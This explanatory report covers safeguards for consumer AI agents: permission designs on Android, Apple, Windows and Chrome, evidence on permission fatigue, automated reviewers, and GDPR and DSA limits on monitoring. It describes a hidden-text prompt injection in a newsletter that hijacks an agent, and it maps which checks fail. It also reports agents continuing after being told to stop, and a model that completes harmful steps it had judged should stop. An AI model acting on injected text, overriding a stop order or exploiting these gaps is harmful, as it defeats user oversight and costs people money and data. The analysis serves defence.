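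Google does not guarantee that these safeguards will work and, like OpenAI, leaves the last part of oversight to the user. It warns that hidden instructions could make Gemini place an order without confirmation, and says that monitoring by the user is the most important protection. It also tells users they are responsible for what Gemini does, including unexpected purchases.

Google's *Android's Agentic Future* describes features that help users supervise an agent, including a live view of its work and a notification that they cannot dismiss while it is running. Google also promises controls for individual apps and a history of which assistants used which apps in the past 24 hours. In *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision*, Mehta and AssembleDebug (2026) describe a new "Agents" page that they found at the end of August in the privacy settings of a test version of Android.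 The page was still empty, but its description suggests that it will include other companies' agents too.

A 24-hour history would help someone who comes home to find their photographs missing, but it would show only that the assistant had opened the photo app, not which email caused the loss.

### Risk ratings on Apple's systems

Apple's new assistant, Siri AI, acts through App Intents, which, much like AppFunctions, are actions that an app's developer declares. Many follow a standard template that Apple calls a schema, such as one for deleting photographs. Apple assigns each schema a risk rating, so developers who adopt one cannot set the rating themselves.

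When Siri's model chooses an action, the system combines the action's risk rating with the current circumstances. If it assesses the overall risk as high, it asks the user to confirm, and the action does not run if the user declines. Deleting data, sending it out and changing shared content all raise the risk. Some actions also require the user to unlock the device first. A developer can make that requirement stricter than Apple's default but not weaker.

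Apple's session uses a kitchen timer to explain why the circumstances matter. Hidden instructions could make the model write further instructions into the timer's label. When the user later asks which timers are running, the model reads the label and is exposed to the attack again. A fixed list of dangerous actions would probably leave out setting a timer, because it looks harmless.

These checks protect actions that go through Siri. Apple's tools for building a separate agent let the app stop any action before it runs, but developers must write the check themselves. Apple recommends such fixed rules as a baseline because developers can reason about them more easily than about a model's judgement.

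Apple has been less clear about what happens afterwards. In a thread on Apple's forum titled *Confirmation, permissions, and reversibility for agentic actions*, a developer asked whether Siri's actions left an audit trail and what the system did when a task failed halfway. An Apple engineer replied that the question belonged in another part of the forum. Cult of Mac reported in June that the new Siri would not come to the EU, so users there may have to wait for both the product and its protections.

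### A separate account on Windows

Microsoft has tried to stop the agent from inheriting the user's rights. In October 2025 it announced a preview in which an agent works under its own Windows account, on its own desktop, while the user does something else. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) explains that the separate account distinguishes the agent's actions from the user's. If photographs disappear from the computer, it is in principle possible to tell whether the agent or the user deleted them.

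Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a feature that, as of December 2025, is off by default. Only an administrator can switch it on, and doing so enables it for everyone who uses the computer. An agent may then ask for access to six personal folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. For each agent, the user can choose to always allow access, be asked every time or never allow it.

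The choice is too coarse because it covers all six folders together. Someone who wants an agent to sort their downloads, and chooses "always" because they are tired of being asked, also lets it change or delete everything in Pictures. Microsoft's principles include finer permissions with time limits and a log that would reveal tampering, and the company was still adding controls to the preview.

Microsoft has since released a more general tool, Microsoft Execution Containers, which appeared as an early preview in June 2026. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) described the aim that month as letting agents work without the full authority of the user's session. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reports that the tool was generally available by 9 October. A developer lists the files and network addresses that an agent needs, and Windows blocks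 the rest. The agent cannot change the list because, as Microsoft puts it in *Microsoft Execution Containers*, "An agent cannot be its own security authority."

The tool relies on a developer or an organisation's IT administrators to set those limits. A household has no IT administrators, so the agent provider would have to draw up the list for its own product. A container also allows good and bad actions alike within its limits, so if the list includes the photo folder, the agent can delete everything in that folder.

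### Limits on websites in Chrome

Chrome's agent is a version of Gemini that reads pages, clicks and types in the user's browser. Parker, who works on Chrome's security team, described its safeguards in December 2025. For each task, a separate component decides which websites are relevant. The full design has one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also act, but Google started with a version that tracks only the second list. The component does not see web page content, so a malicious page cannot cause it to add a site.

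A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether each action the agent proposes serves the user's stated goal. It receives only a description of the action, without any web content. If it rejects the action, the agent must plan again, and after repeated failures the agent can return control to the user. A third program examines every page for hidden instructions while the agent works.

Chrome also asks the user before the agent signs in with a saved password or opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks and medical services. It identifies these sites from a fixed list, so this check does not depend on a model's judgement. Before making a purchase or payment or sending a message, the agent "will try to pause" and either ask permission or let the user complete the step. A work log shows each step as it happens, and the user can stop the task at any time.

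Google tests the design with automatically generated malicious sites and offers researchers up to $20,000 for serious breaches. Parker does not give the success rate of the attacks, so it is hard to judge how well the safeguards work together. The safeguards are also part of Google's own agent. Another company's agent may run in Chrome as an extension with permission to read and change data on every site, and its safeguards depend on the company that made it.

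The table compares the designs. The dates are those of the announcement or release, and several of the features were still in preview.

| System | How the agent acts | Main limit | When the user must step in | Record for the user | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android AppFunctions | Calls functions that apps declare | Special permission; declared functions only | No general rule in Google's overview | "Agents" page in beta, August 2026 | Announced February 2026; private preview with Gemini in May 2026 |
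| Android Computer Control, with Gemini | Operates apps' screens | Preinstalled assistants; Google's list of apps | Payments, passwords and sign-ins; usually messages | Live view; 24-hour history to come | March 2026; 114 apps by November 2026 |
| Apple App Intents, with Siri AI | Runs actions that apps declare | Declared actions only; some need an unlocked device | Actions that the system rates as high-risk | None described in Apple's session | Presented June 2026 |
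| Windows agent workspace | Works in its own account and desktop | Six personal folders, by consent | Access to folders and to connected tools | Agent's actions separate from the user's | Preview from October 2025; consent for each agent by December 2025 |
| Microsoft Execution Containers | Runs inside a container | Files and network addresses on a fixed list | Depends on the developer | Depends on the developer | Preview June 2026; general release October 2026 |
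| Chrome with Gemini | Reads, clicks and types on websites | Sites relevant to the task | Banking and medical sites, saved passwords, payments, messages | Work log of each step | Design published December 2025 |

All of these limits apply on the user's device. If an agent runs on its provider's servers and reaches the user's mail with an access token, the phone's operating system can detect little more than an app exchanging data with a server. The mail company's permissions then matter more than Android's or iOS's.

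### Store review

App stores and extension stores check software before people install it. This check is a much slower control than a permission because it applies once to each version of an app, not to each action. It can still keep out a product that asks for far more access than it needs.

Apple's most relevant rule is App Store guideline 5.1.2(i). In November 2025 Apple changed it to require developers to disclose when they share personal data with third parties, "including with third-party AI", and to get explicit permission first (Storyboard18, *Apple tightens App review rules on AI data sharing*, 2025). Apple may remove an app that shares user data without consent (Sifaoui, *Apple updates App Store rules*, 2025). The rule covers any agent provider that uses another company's model, because the agent sends that company the text of the user's mailbox.

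Apple enforces its rule on sharing users' data with AI services. In *iOS App Review*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer complains that Apple repeatedly rejected an app despite several improvements. Apple's reviewers objected that the app did not clearly explain what data it sent to an AI service and who received it, or ask the user's permission. But an app that follows the rule could still empty the user's bank account, because the rule covers where data goes and not what an agent does with its access.

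Other store rules, most of them older than consumer agents, restrict the methods an agent might use. Google Play limits the use of Android's accessibility service, which can read the screen and press buttons for people with disabilities and could let an agent operate other apps. The Chrome Web Store requires extensions to request the narrowest permissions they need and forbids them to run code from outside the extension. Apple similarly bars apps from downloading code to add or change features.

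The rules on code are meant to ensure that users run the same code that the reviewer examined. With an agent, the reviewer can examine the app but not most of its behaviour, which depends on a model that usually runs on a server. The agent provider can replace that model without submitting a new version of the app. Even if the model stays the same, a reviewer who tries the agent for an hour is unlikely to give it the particular input, such as a newsletter, that makes it misbehave. Stores could require safeguards that reviewers can check, such as a confirmation step before every payment, with no way for the model to skip it. That would suit store review better than trying to predict what an agent will do.

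An app store also cannot control agents that people can use without going through the store. An agent on a website needs no installation, and people can download OpenClaw to a computer without an app store.

### The newsletter in Chrome

Suppose the user with the family photographs is logged in to separate websites for mail, photos and banking, and asks Chrome's agent to tidy the inbox and pay any small bills. Chrome first determines which sites the task requires. It requires the mail site and, because of the bills, the bank's site. It does not require the photo site, so the agent cannot act there.

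The agent then opens the newsletter with the white text. Chrome's detector may recognise the hidden instructions and block any action based on them. But Parker acknowledges that the detector cannot catch everything, so suppose it misses them and the agent tries to delete the archive.

To do that, the agent has to open the photo site. Chrome checks any new site against the user's request before the agent can go there, and a photo archive has nothing to do with tidying an inbox or paying bills. This check should save the photographs without anyone having to notice the problem. If the family had kept the pictures as email attachments, however, the agent would already have been on a permitted site. The critic would then have had to decide whether deleting a few thousand old messages was part of tidying up, and it might well have allowed the deletion.

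The 900 euros are harder to protect, since the bank is a permitted site and a payment fits the task. The critic might reject the payment because 900 euros is not a small bill, but it has no access to the newsletter, so it cannot detect that the instruction came from a stranger. Chrome would have asked the user for permission before the agent opened the bank's site, but the user would have had to grant it anyway to pay the electricity bill.

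The remaining safeguard is the confirmation before the payment. If the agent pauses as Google intends, the money stays in the account until the user answers, even if that takes all afternoon. The attack then succeeds only if the user approves a payment of 900 euros to an unfamiliar account, perhaps on a small screen and just after approving the electricity bill.

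## Evidence on permission fatigue

Many safeguards on phones, computers and browsers rely on permission prompts, which are requests that the user allow a particular access or action before it happens. A prompt can fail because the user does not notice it, misunderstands what it allows, or approves it out of habit. Strictly, permission fatigue is only the decline in attention as prompts become frequent or routine, though people often use the term for all three failures. A more prominent prompt helps someone who overlooks it, and plainer wording helps someone who misreads it, but neither does much for someone who has already answered dozens of prompts that day.

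### The phone studies

In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues studied the list of permissions Android then showed before each installation. Users had to accept the whole list or give up the app. The researchers surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install apps, without telling them the study was about security. About 17 percent of survey respondents said they had looked at the permissions when they last installed an app. Of the 24 people whose attention the researchers could assess in person, 4 looked at the list, 10 knew it existed but ignored it, and 10 had never noticed it.

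Understanding was worse, with only 8 of 302 respondents correctly answering all three multiple-choice questions about what permissions allow. An answer counted only if it included every correct option and no wrong one, and about half of the answers were at least partly right. But some misunderstandings were serious. Android listed the permission to make phone calls under "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought this permission let an app charge their credit card as thought it let an app make calls.

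The study found only slight evidence of fatigue. Three of the ten people who knew about the list but ignored it said they used to read it.

Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, asked what people would refuse if they knew what their apps were doing. They gave 36 people modified phones for a week and recorded 27 million requests for protected resources, three quarters of them when the user had no visible sign that the app was running. They then showed participants screenshots taken when apps made sensitive requests. Thirty of the 36 would have blocked at least one request, and participants would have blocked 35 percent of 423 requests. The most common reason was that the app did not seem to need the data for its task.

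Asking users about each request would have been impractical because apps obtained sensitive data, mostly the user's location, about 5,100 times per person per day. Participants gave their opinions in a survey afterward, so the 35 percent figure reflects their preferences and doesn't establish how they would have answered real prompts.

Android has since replaced the permission list shown at installation with prompts that appear while an app is running, so these percentages are out of date. Judging a request by its relevance to the task also works less well with agents.

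### What approval rates can show

Most usage data on agents comes from Claude Code, so it describes programmers. Claude Code used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97 percent.

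Many users turn off the prompts altogether. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of Anthropic's February report on agent autonomy, people with fewer than 50 sessions use full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and people with at least 750 use it in over 40 percent. Anthropic interprets this as trust growing gradually, but notes that some users may be changing a default that did not suit them. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, about 9 percent of the time compared with 5 percent for beginners. Some of them evidently still pay attention, but watch the agent and step in instead of approving each step.

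Many accidents involve automatic approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the user's files. Because the reports cover only failures, they cannot show how often automatic approval causes no problems.

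A high approval rate may only mean that most requests were fine, and Anthropic accepts that most of them probably were. If one request in 2,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.95 percent, while someone who approves 97 percent refuses 60 requests for every harmful one they receive. That looks more like excessive caution than fatigue. Approval rates alone can't settle the question, because a careful user and one who clicks without reading can have the same rate. To tell them apart, researchers have to deliberately include unwanted requests and count how many people refuse them.

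### Catching a harmful request

Anthropic tested how people respond to permission prompts, using 1,053 paid testers working on programming tasks. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

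That drop looks like permission fatigue in the strict sense. But even early in a session, testers approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands, so fatigue explains only a small part of the failure. In the other cases, testers presumably did not read the command, did not understand it or did not care. They probably were less careful than they would be at home, because nothing of their own was at risk in the test environment. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing manual approval with automated review, so an independent replication would be welcome.

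Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 US residents who did not work in software, a group much more like the users of consumer agents. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in a day of email, travel and purchases. Eleven actions were part of the assigned task and seven went beyond it, for example by reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The prompts described each action in plain language.

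Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of the seven unrequested actions. They distinguished among these actions quite sensibly, with 88 percent allowing a call to the airport to confirm the flight but only 21 percent allowing a public post announcing that the user was travelling. Still, 35 percent let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, and the same share let it read recent bank transactions.

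The two studies differ too much to show that consumers are four times as vigilant as programmers. More than a third of the actions in Yan's study were unrequested, whereas Anthropic's testers had one dangerous command to find in a whole session. Some of Yan's participants may also have wanted the $12 travel insurance that the assistant offered to buy. Yan's study took about 11 minutes, which is hardly long enough for a habit to form.

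A smaller study, *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), also tested ordinary web tasks. Its 22 participants did some tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's browser agent Operator doing others, on websites with manipulative designs such as pre-ticked boxes. They avoided the manipulation more often as supervisors than when working alone for 10 of the 16 designs and less often for 2, though each figure is based on only about a dozen people. Supervisors often avoided it by ending the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, which had no consequences in a recording. They almost always examined explicit requests for confirmation, such as before an order. Otherwise they tended to accept whatever the agent did, and they noticed fewer of the manipulative designs than when they worked alone.

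People's sense of control is a poor guide to how well they supervise. Yan's participants reported similarly high control under all the permission designs, although one design let through many more unrequested actions. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced work with hidden defects. They were often highly confident when they missed the defects. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave people a better interface for checking an agent's work, which helped them find errors faster and raised their confidence, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

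The programmers' figures should not be applied directly to consumers. Most consumers could not work out what a command does, as programmers often can, so technical prompts would probably protect them even less. But consumers need no expertise to understand a request to pay 900 euros to an unfamiliar account. Consumer agents may also ask for permission less often than programming agents, so approving requests would become less of a habit. Consumers would probably still tend to stop reading after dozens of harmless requests, since this tendency doesn't depend on programming. The longer trials with real consequences that Yan calls for would show how quickly it develops.

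### Forty prompts a day

Suppose a consumer agent asks for permission 40 times a day, and one request in 2,000 is harmful. The user then answers 14,600 prompts a year, of which an average of 7.3 are harmful. A user who catches 13.6 percent of those, as Anthropic's testers did, approves about 6.3 harmful actions a year. At about 8 seconds per prompt, the average in Yan's study, answering all the prompts takes about 32 hours a year.

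Now suppose that software screens the requests and asks the user about only four a day. It shows the user 90 percent of the harmful requests and allows the other 10 percent. About one prompt in 220 is now harmful. The table shows how many harmful actions happen in a year under different assumptions about the user's attention.

| Prompts a day | Share of harmful requests caught | Harmful actions a year |
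|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5% of those shown, like Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts | 6.9 |
| 40 | 13.6% of those shown, like the testers overall | 6.3 |
| 4 | 13.6% of those shown | 6.4 |
| 4 | 17% of those shown, like the testers early in a session | 6.2 |
| 4 | 59.6% of those shown, like Yan's participants | 3.4 |
| None | 89% of all harmful requests, blocked by software | 0.8 |

Removing nine in ten prompts saves the user 29 hours a year, but by itself it slightly increases harm, because the software misses some requests that the user might have caught. To make up for this, the user has to catch slightly more than 15 percent of the remaining harmful requests. Above that rate, fewer prompts are safer, but the benefit is large only if the user takes each prompt much more seriously. If the share the user catches rises only from 5 to 17 percent, the yearly total of harms falls from 6.9 to 6.2.

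Yan's results give some reason to doubt that fewer prompts automatically lead to better review. One group saw only the ten actions that a model had flagged as needing approval, including all seven unrequested ones. They blocked 53.9 percent of those seven, no better than the people who reviewed all 18 actions. But 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so cutting prompts could help more when people face 40 every day.

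The rate of one in 2,000 is an assumption. If the true rate were half as high, every figure in the last column would halve and the comparison would stay the same. The table also counts a wrongly archived newsletter and an emptied bank account as one harmful action each, so a system that catches the worst cases could be more useful than its total suggests.

### Asking less often

Agents could ask for permission only before irreversible actions. This could remove nearly all prompts, since such actions were rare in the agent traffic that Anthropic analysed. Encouragingly, the supervisors in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* examined confirmations before orders, but the study did not compare this rule with more frequent prompts. Sending private data would also have to count as irreversible, because nobody can make the recipient forget it. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during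 which the user can cancel, or a chance to undo the action afterwards.

Another remedy is to have the user approve a plan once, before the agent starts. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans but 3 percent of individual requests. They evidently read the plans, although a programmer may reject one for being inelegant rather than dangerous. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising agents on live websites, with 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but participants were not correspondingly better at stopping such actions when they occurred.

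Plans seem to work mainly by preventing problems. They defend well against misunderstandings but poorly against hidden instructions, which the agent reads only after the user has approved the plan. To guard against those instructions, software would have to hold the agent to the plan and ask the user again before any departure from it.

A system could also learn from the user's earlier decisions. Wijesekera and colleagues built a program to predict which requests a user would want to block. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.7 for requests made while the phone's screen was on and 0.8 for those made while it was off. Users' preferences differed so much that the researchers thought a system would have to learn them for each person. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) describes the resulting design, which grants or refuses access automatically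 and asks the user only when it cannot decide. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) extends the approach to agents.

A system trained on habitual approvals learns to reproduce them. A program that approved everything would correctly predict 97 percent of Claude Code users' decisions but never stop anything. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tests a more cautious system that reuses an approval only within set limits, but its user study had only 16 participants.

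Letting users write their own rules did not help in Yan's study. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent was about to act. They then blocked only about 40 percent of the unrequested actions, and they had personally approved 133 of the 148 that went ahead. Setting a rule may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the study cannot confirm this.

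### Automated review

Automated review has had the best results of any remedy so far. In Claude Code, a separate model checks proposed actions that could do serious damage. Like the critic in Chrome, it is given no web content. Anthropic gives it only the user's messages and the agent's commands, without the agent's explanations.

The reviewer blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers saw. In an earlier test, it missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. It also blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions, which would mean roughly one a week for the user with 40 requests a day. That seems tolerable, especially as the agent can usually find another way to do the task.

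A reviewer can be useful even when it is the same model as the agent. *SEAM* (2026) had models judge harmful tasks and separately carry out the same tasks as agents. GLM-5.3-Flash judged that 405 of 450 tasks should stop, but as an agent it completed the harmful step in 164 of those 405.

In Yan's study, the screening model flagged every unrequested action, and participants then approved 46 percent of them. Blocking everything the model flagged would have prevented all the unrequested actions, but also 3 of the 11 actions that the task required. Someone has to be able to approve those three. The user can do this, but it is difficult to give them that power without also letting them approve unrequested actions.

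In October 2026 Anthropic announced that automated review would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, though its published results are for Claude Code. It still advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. An instruction to pay any small bills in the inbox could easily lead to this mistake. If the newsletter had asked for 40 euros instead of 900, the instruction would have seemed to authorise the payment.

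## The privacy cost of monitoring personal agents

A reviewer would be more likely to catch a fraudulent payment of 40 euros if it knew which bills the user owed and whom they normally paid, but to learn this it would have to read more of their mail and bank records. Most improvements in supervising personal agents reduce privacy in this way, because they require a program or a person to see more of the user's life.

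### More than a chat log

An agent's log contains what a person chose to type, as a chat log does, but also whatever the agent came across while it worked. According to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*, ChatGPT can read the screen, click and type in the apps and websites a user allows. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* suggests tasks such as tracking a parcel with details from a connected email account.

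OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the help page for a product that OpenAI has since replaced with ChatGPT Work, explains that the agent took screenshots of its browser window to navigate web pages. OpenAI kept them with the conversation. The agent took no screenshots while the user controlled the browser, for example to enter a password. That was sensible, but it also meant that OpenAI would have no screenshot if the user typed the password into a fake page.

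Much of this material is about other people. Suppose a user connects an agent to a mailbox that holds 20,000 messages from 600 correspondents, including a sister who writes about her cancer treatment. The company can then process the words of all 600, though they never agreed to its terms. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, warns in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) that an agent's logs hold data about the people whose information it handles as well as its users, and may include people whose data nobody meant to process.

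Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act deals poorly with agents that move between personal and professional settings. Their standard is contextual integrity, the idea that information should flow only in ways that fit the setting in which people shared it. For example, a woman who writes to her brother has no reason to expect a fraud classifier to read her letter too.

### Classifiers, logs and aggregate analysis

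Monitoring usually starts with software. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers (programs that sort content into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares files with known ones. A classifier that scores a message and immediately discards it reduces the user's privacy relatively little.

But such a classifier checks each exchange alone, and some dangers appear only across many exchanges. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a request, hoping one will get past the safeguards. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) mentions an agent that continues to act after being told to stop. Each of its actions might look harmless if the classifier's input did not include the order to stop.

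Companies therefore store logs. The table gives the periods for consumer products, from OpenAI's page on chat retention, its ChatGPT agent page and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*

| Material | How long the company keeps it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions for legal reasons and de-identified data |
| ChatGPT agent's chats and screenshots | Until the user deletes them, then up to 90 days |
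| Claude chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| Claude chats that the user allows Anthropic to train on | Up to 5 years, in de-identified form |
| Claude sessions that software flags as breaking the usage policy | Up to 2 years for the content and 7 years for the classifier's scores |
| Feedback sent to Anthropic, with the related data | 5 years |

The rule for flagged sessions could affect victims as well as offenders. If a hijacked agent sends fraudulent emails from its owner's account, the session may look like abuse by the owner, and Anthropic could then keep the owner's mail for two years. Anthropic also reserves the right to keep any session for as long as necessary to obey the law, resolve disputes or combat policy violations.

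Aggregate analysis shows a company how people use its product without employees having to read individual sessions. Anthropic described its system for this, Clio, in December 2024. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, a model describes each group, and the system removes groups that contain too few users. Analysts then work with the remaining descriptions.

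Clio can reveal patterns that no single conversation shows. Anthropic used it to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although none of their conversations broke the rules individually. Clio protects users from curious employees, but it does less for someone who objects to any processing of their letters, because a model still has to read every conversation in the sample.

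### Human review and the police

When OpenAI's software flags an account or conversation, trained staff assess it in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. This is fairer than letting a classifier decide, since software often fails to recognise jokes or fiction. It is also more intrusive, and with an agent the context might be a week of the user's email. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI let a limited number of employees and contractors view content, including screenshots, and logged their access. They could view it to investigate abuse, provide support, handle legal matters or, unless the user had opted out, improve OpenAI's models.

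Some reviews end with a report to the police. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it "may refer" a case to law enforcement if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, as Al-Sibai reported in Futurism. By April 2026 the wording was firmer, and OpenAI now notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". A case can qualify without the user mentioning a target, a weapon and a time.

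OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for the figure. Outsiders can't judge whether 200 is too many or too few without knowing how many cases the reviewers examined or how many referrals the police considered justified. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026).

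One case shows why reporting users to law enforcement is both valuable and difficult. A Florida man repeatedly told ChatGPT in March that he would kill his former girlfriend, and described where he would wait for her. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) recounts that he pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. He had also told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns, but his lawyer later said that he owned none. OpenAI could hardly have checked that from the chat, and waiting for proof would have been reckless.

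Anthropic also makes referrals. Wilkins (2026) writes in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that a woman in Florida faces a felony charge after telling Claude about her violent ideas. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, the consultant Brinsa (2026) counts two referrals by Anthropic within six weeks and criticises the company for not publishing a threshold for either.

These cases all began with something a user typed, but an agent also reads what other people write. OpenAI's policy is about users and their conversations. It does not specify what reviewers do when an agent finds a threat in an email from a stranger, who has no account to suspend and no way to appeal.

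The police can also ask the company for user data. Under its policy for government requests, OpenAI (2025) discloses such data only in response to valid legal process or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury.

### The New York Times order

Logs that a company keeps for one purpose can end up serving others. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had asked it to delete. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and feared that evidence was disappearing. The judge denied a ChatGPT user's request to join the case to defend his privacy.

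The order covered ordinary consumer accounts, including paid ones. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or business customers with zero-data-retention contracts, under which OpenAI stores no prompts or answers. OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep what it had already saved. That November, the judge separately ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million de-identified chats, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

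The publishers had not accused any of these users of anything. Courts routinely order companies to preserve evidence, and a similar order could cover an agent's logs. Summaries in those logs often repeat what other people wrote in their emails. A lawsuit could therefore override a company's promise to delete data within 30 days, so the data is reliably protected only if the company never stores it.

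### Who answers under the GDPR

The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, does not apply to a natural person who processes data "in the course of a purely personal or household activity" (Article 2(2)(c)). Someone whose agent sorts the family mail should normally qualify for this exemption, but the Court of Justice reads it narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the court refused the exemption to a woman who had written about her parish colleagues on a public website, and in *Ryneš* (2014) to a man whose home camera also filmed the street. If an agent posts its owner's complaints about the neighbours online, the owner could lose the exemption too.

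The household exemption does not cover the agent provider, because under Recital 18 the GDPR still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for household processing. A controller decides why and how to process personal data, while a processor handles data on someone else's behalf. A provider whose agent sorts mail on the user's instructions could arguably be either. When the provider scans the same mail for abuse, it is a controller for that monitoring because it is pursuing its own purpose.

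The AEPD's guidance is for organisations that use agents and expressly excludes domestic use, so it applies to consumer agents only by analogy. Under the guidance, a company that supplies a complete agent service to an organisation is generally a processor, but it may also have purposes of its own, such as security or retraining a model, and these can be legitimate.

Every controller needs a legal basis under Article 6. Consent works badly here because the user cannot consent on behalf of the people who wrote to them, and anyone who took over the account could withdraw consent and switch off the monitoring. A contract with the user can justify processing that is objectively indispensable to the service they ordered, which might include checking payments for fraud, but the 600 correspondents have no contract with the company.

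A legal obligation is a sufficient basis for monitoring only if the law is reasonably clear about what it requires, and the AI Act's duty to monitor models does not require companies to read anyone's mail. Protecting vital interests may justify calling the police about a threat to life, but it hardly justifies the routine scanning needed to discover one.

The most promising basis is legitimate interests. The company must identify a legitimate interest and show that the processing is necessary for it and that the rights and interests of the people concerned do not outweigh it. The GDPR's recitals mention fraud prevention and network security as examples. The AEPD accepts this basis for cybersecurity processing that is necessary and proportionate. Checking an agent's actions for signs of hijacking should pass the test, since it also protects the sister, whose letters an attacker might steal.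 Storing every message the agent has read in case one later proves useful probably would not pass.

Details of the sister's cancer treatment are also subject to Article 9 of the GDPR, which prohibits processing health data and other sensitive categories unless a specific exception applies. Legitimate interests is not one of those exceptions. The user can explicitly consent for their own health data, but no exception clearly fits the sister's. Spam filters have scanned the same kind of letters for decades, so regulators are unlikely to forbid the scan itself. A company would find it harder to justify storing the letters or showing them to its staff.

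Data minimisation limits monitoring even when it has a legal basis. The AEPD gives the example of an agent that answers email. The agent does not need the recipient's name to check the spelling, and it needs the name to send the message but does not need to analyse the content. The same reasoning applies to an overseer. A program that enforces a spending limit needs the amount and recipient of each payment, but not the text of a newsletter the agent reads. A program that looks for hidden instructions does need that text, but only for a moment. The AEPD also recommends strict retention periods and pseudonymised logs that contain only what traceability and security require.

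However, the AEPD lists both excessive retention and shifting all responsibility to users among the threats that agents pose. A company that avoided excessive retention by keeping no logs and telling users to watch the agent themselves would be shifting that responsibility to them. Article 22 also generally lets people demand that a human reconsider a decision if software alone made it and it significantly affects them. Closing an account that holds someone's mail and photographs may well count as such a decision, and the employee who reconsiders it will have to read some of the logs.

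### The ban on general monitoring

Article 8 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, bans general obligations on intermediaries to monitor the information they transmit or store, or to look actively for signs of illegal activity. A law that required companies to watch every personal agent might seem to conflict with this ban. Article 8 leaves companies free to monitor voluntarily, and under Article 7 they do not lose their protection from liability merely because they look for illegal content in good faith.

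Article 8 of the DSA protects an agent provider only to the extent that it acts as an intermediary, meaning a service that transmits, caches or hosts information supplied by its users. A company that hosts photographs clearly qualifies. An agent provider arguably qualifies for the files and conversations it stores at the user's request. But when an agent decides to send 900 euros to a stranger, the instruction comes from the provider's own system, not from information the user gave it to store.

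Article 8 would therefore probably allow a duty to check the agent's own payments and deletions, but not a duty to search everything in the user's storage for illegal material. The boundary would be hard to apply because the evidence that a deletion is wrong may be in the stored files. The Court of Justice has not yet settled how the DSA applies to agents.

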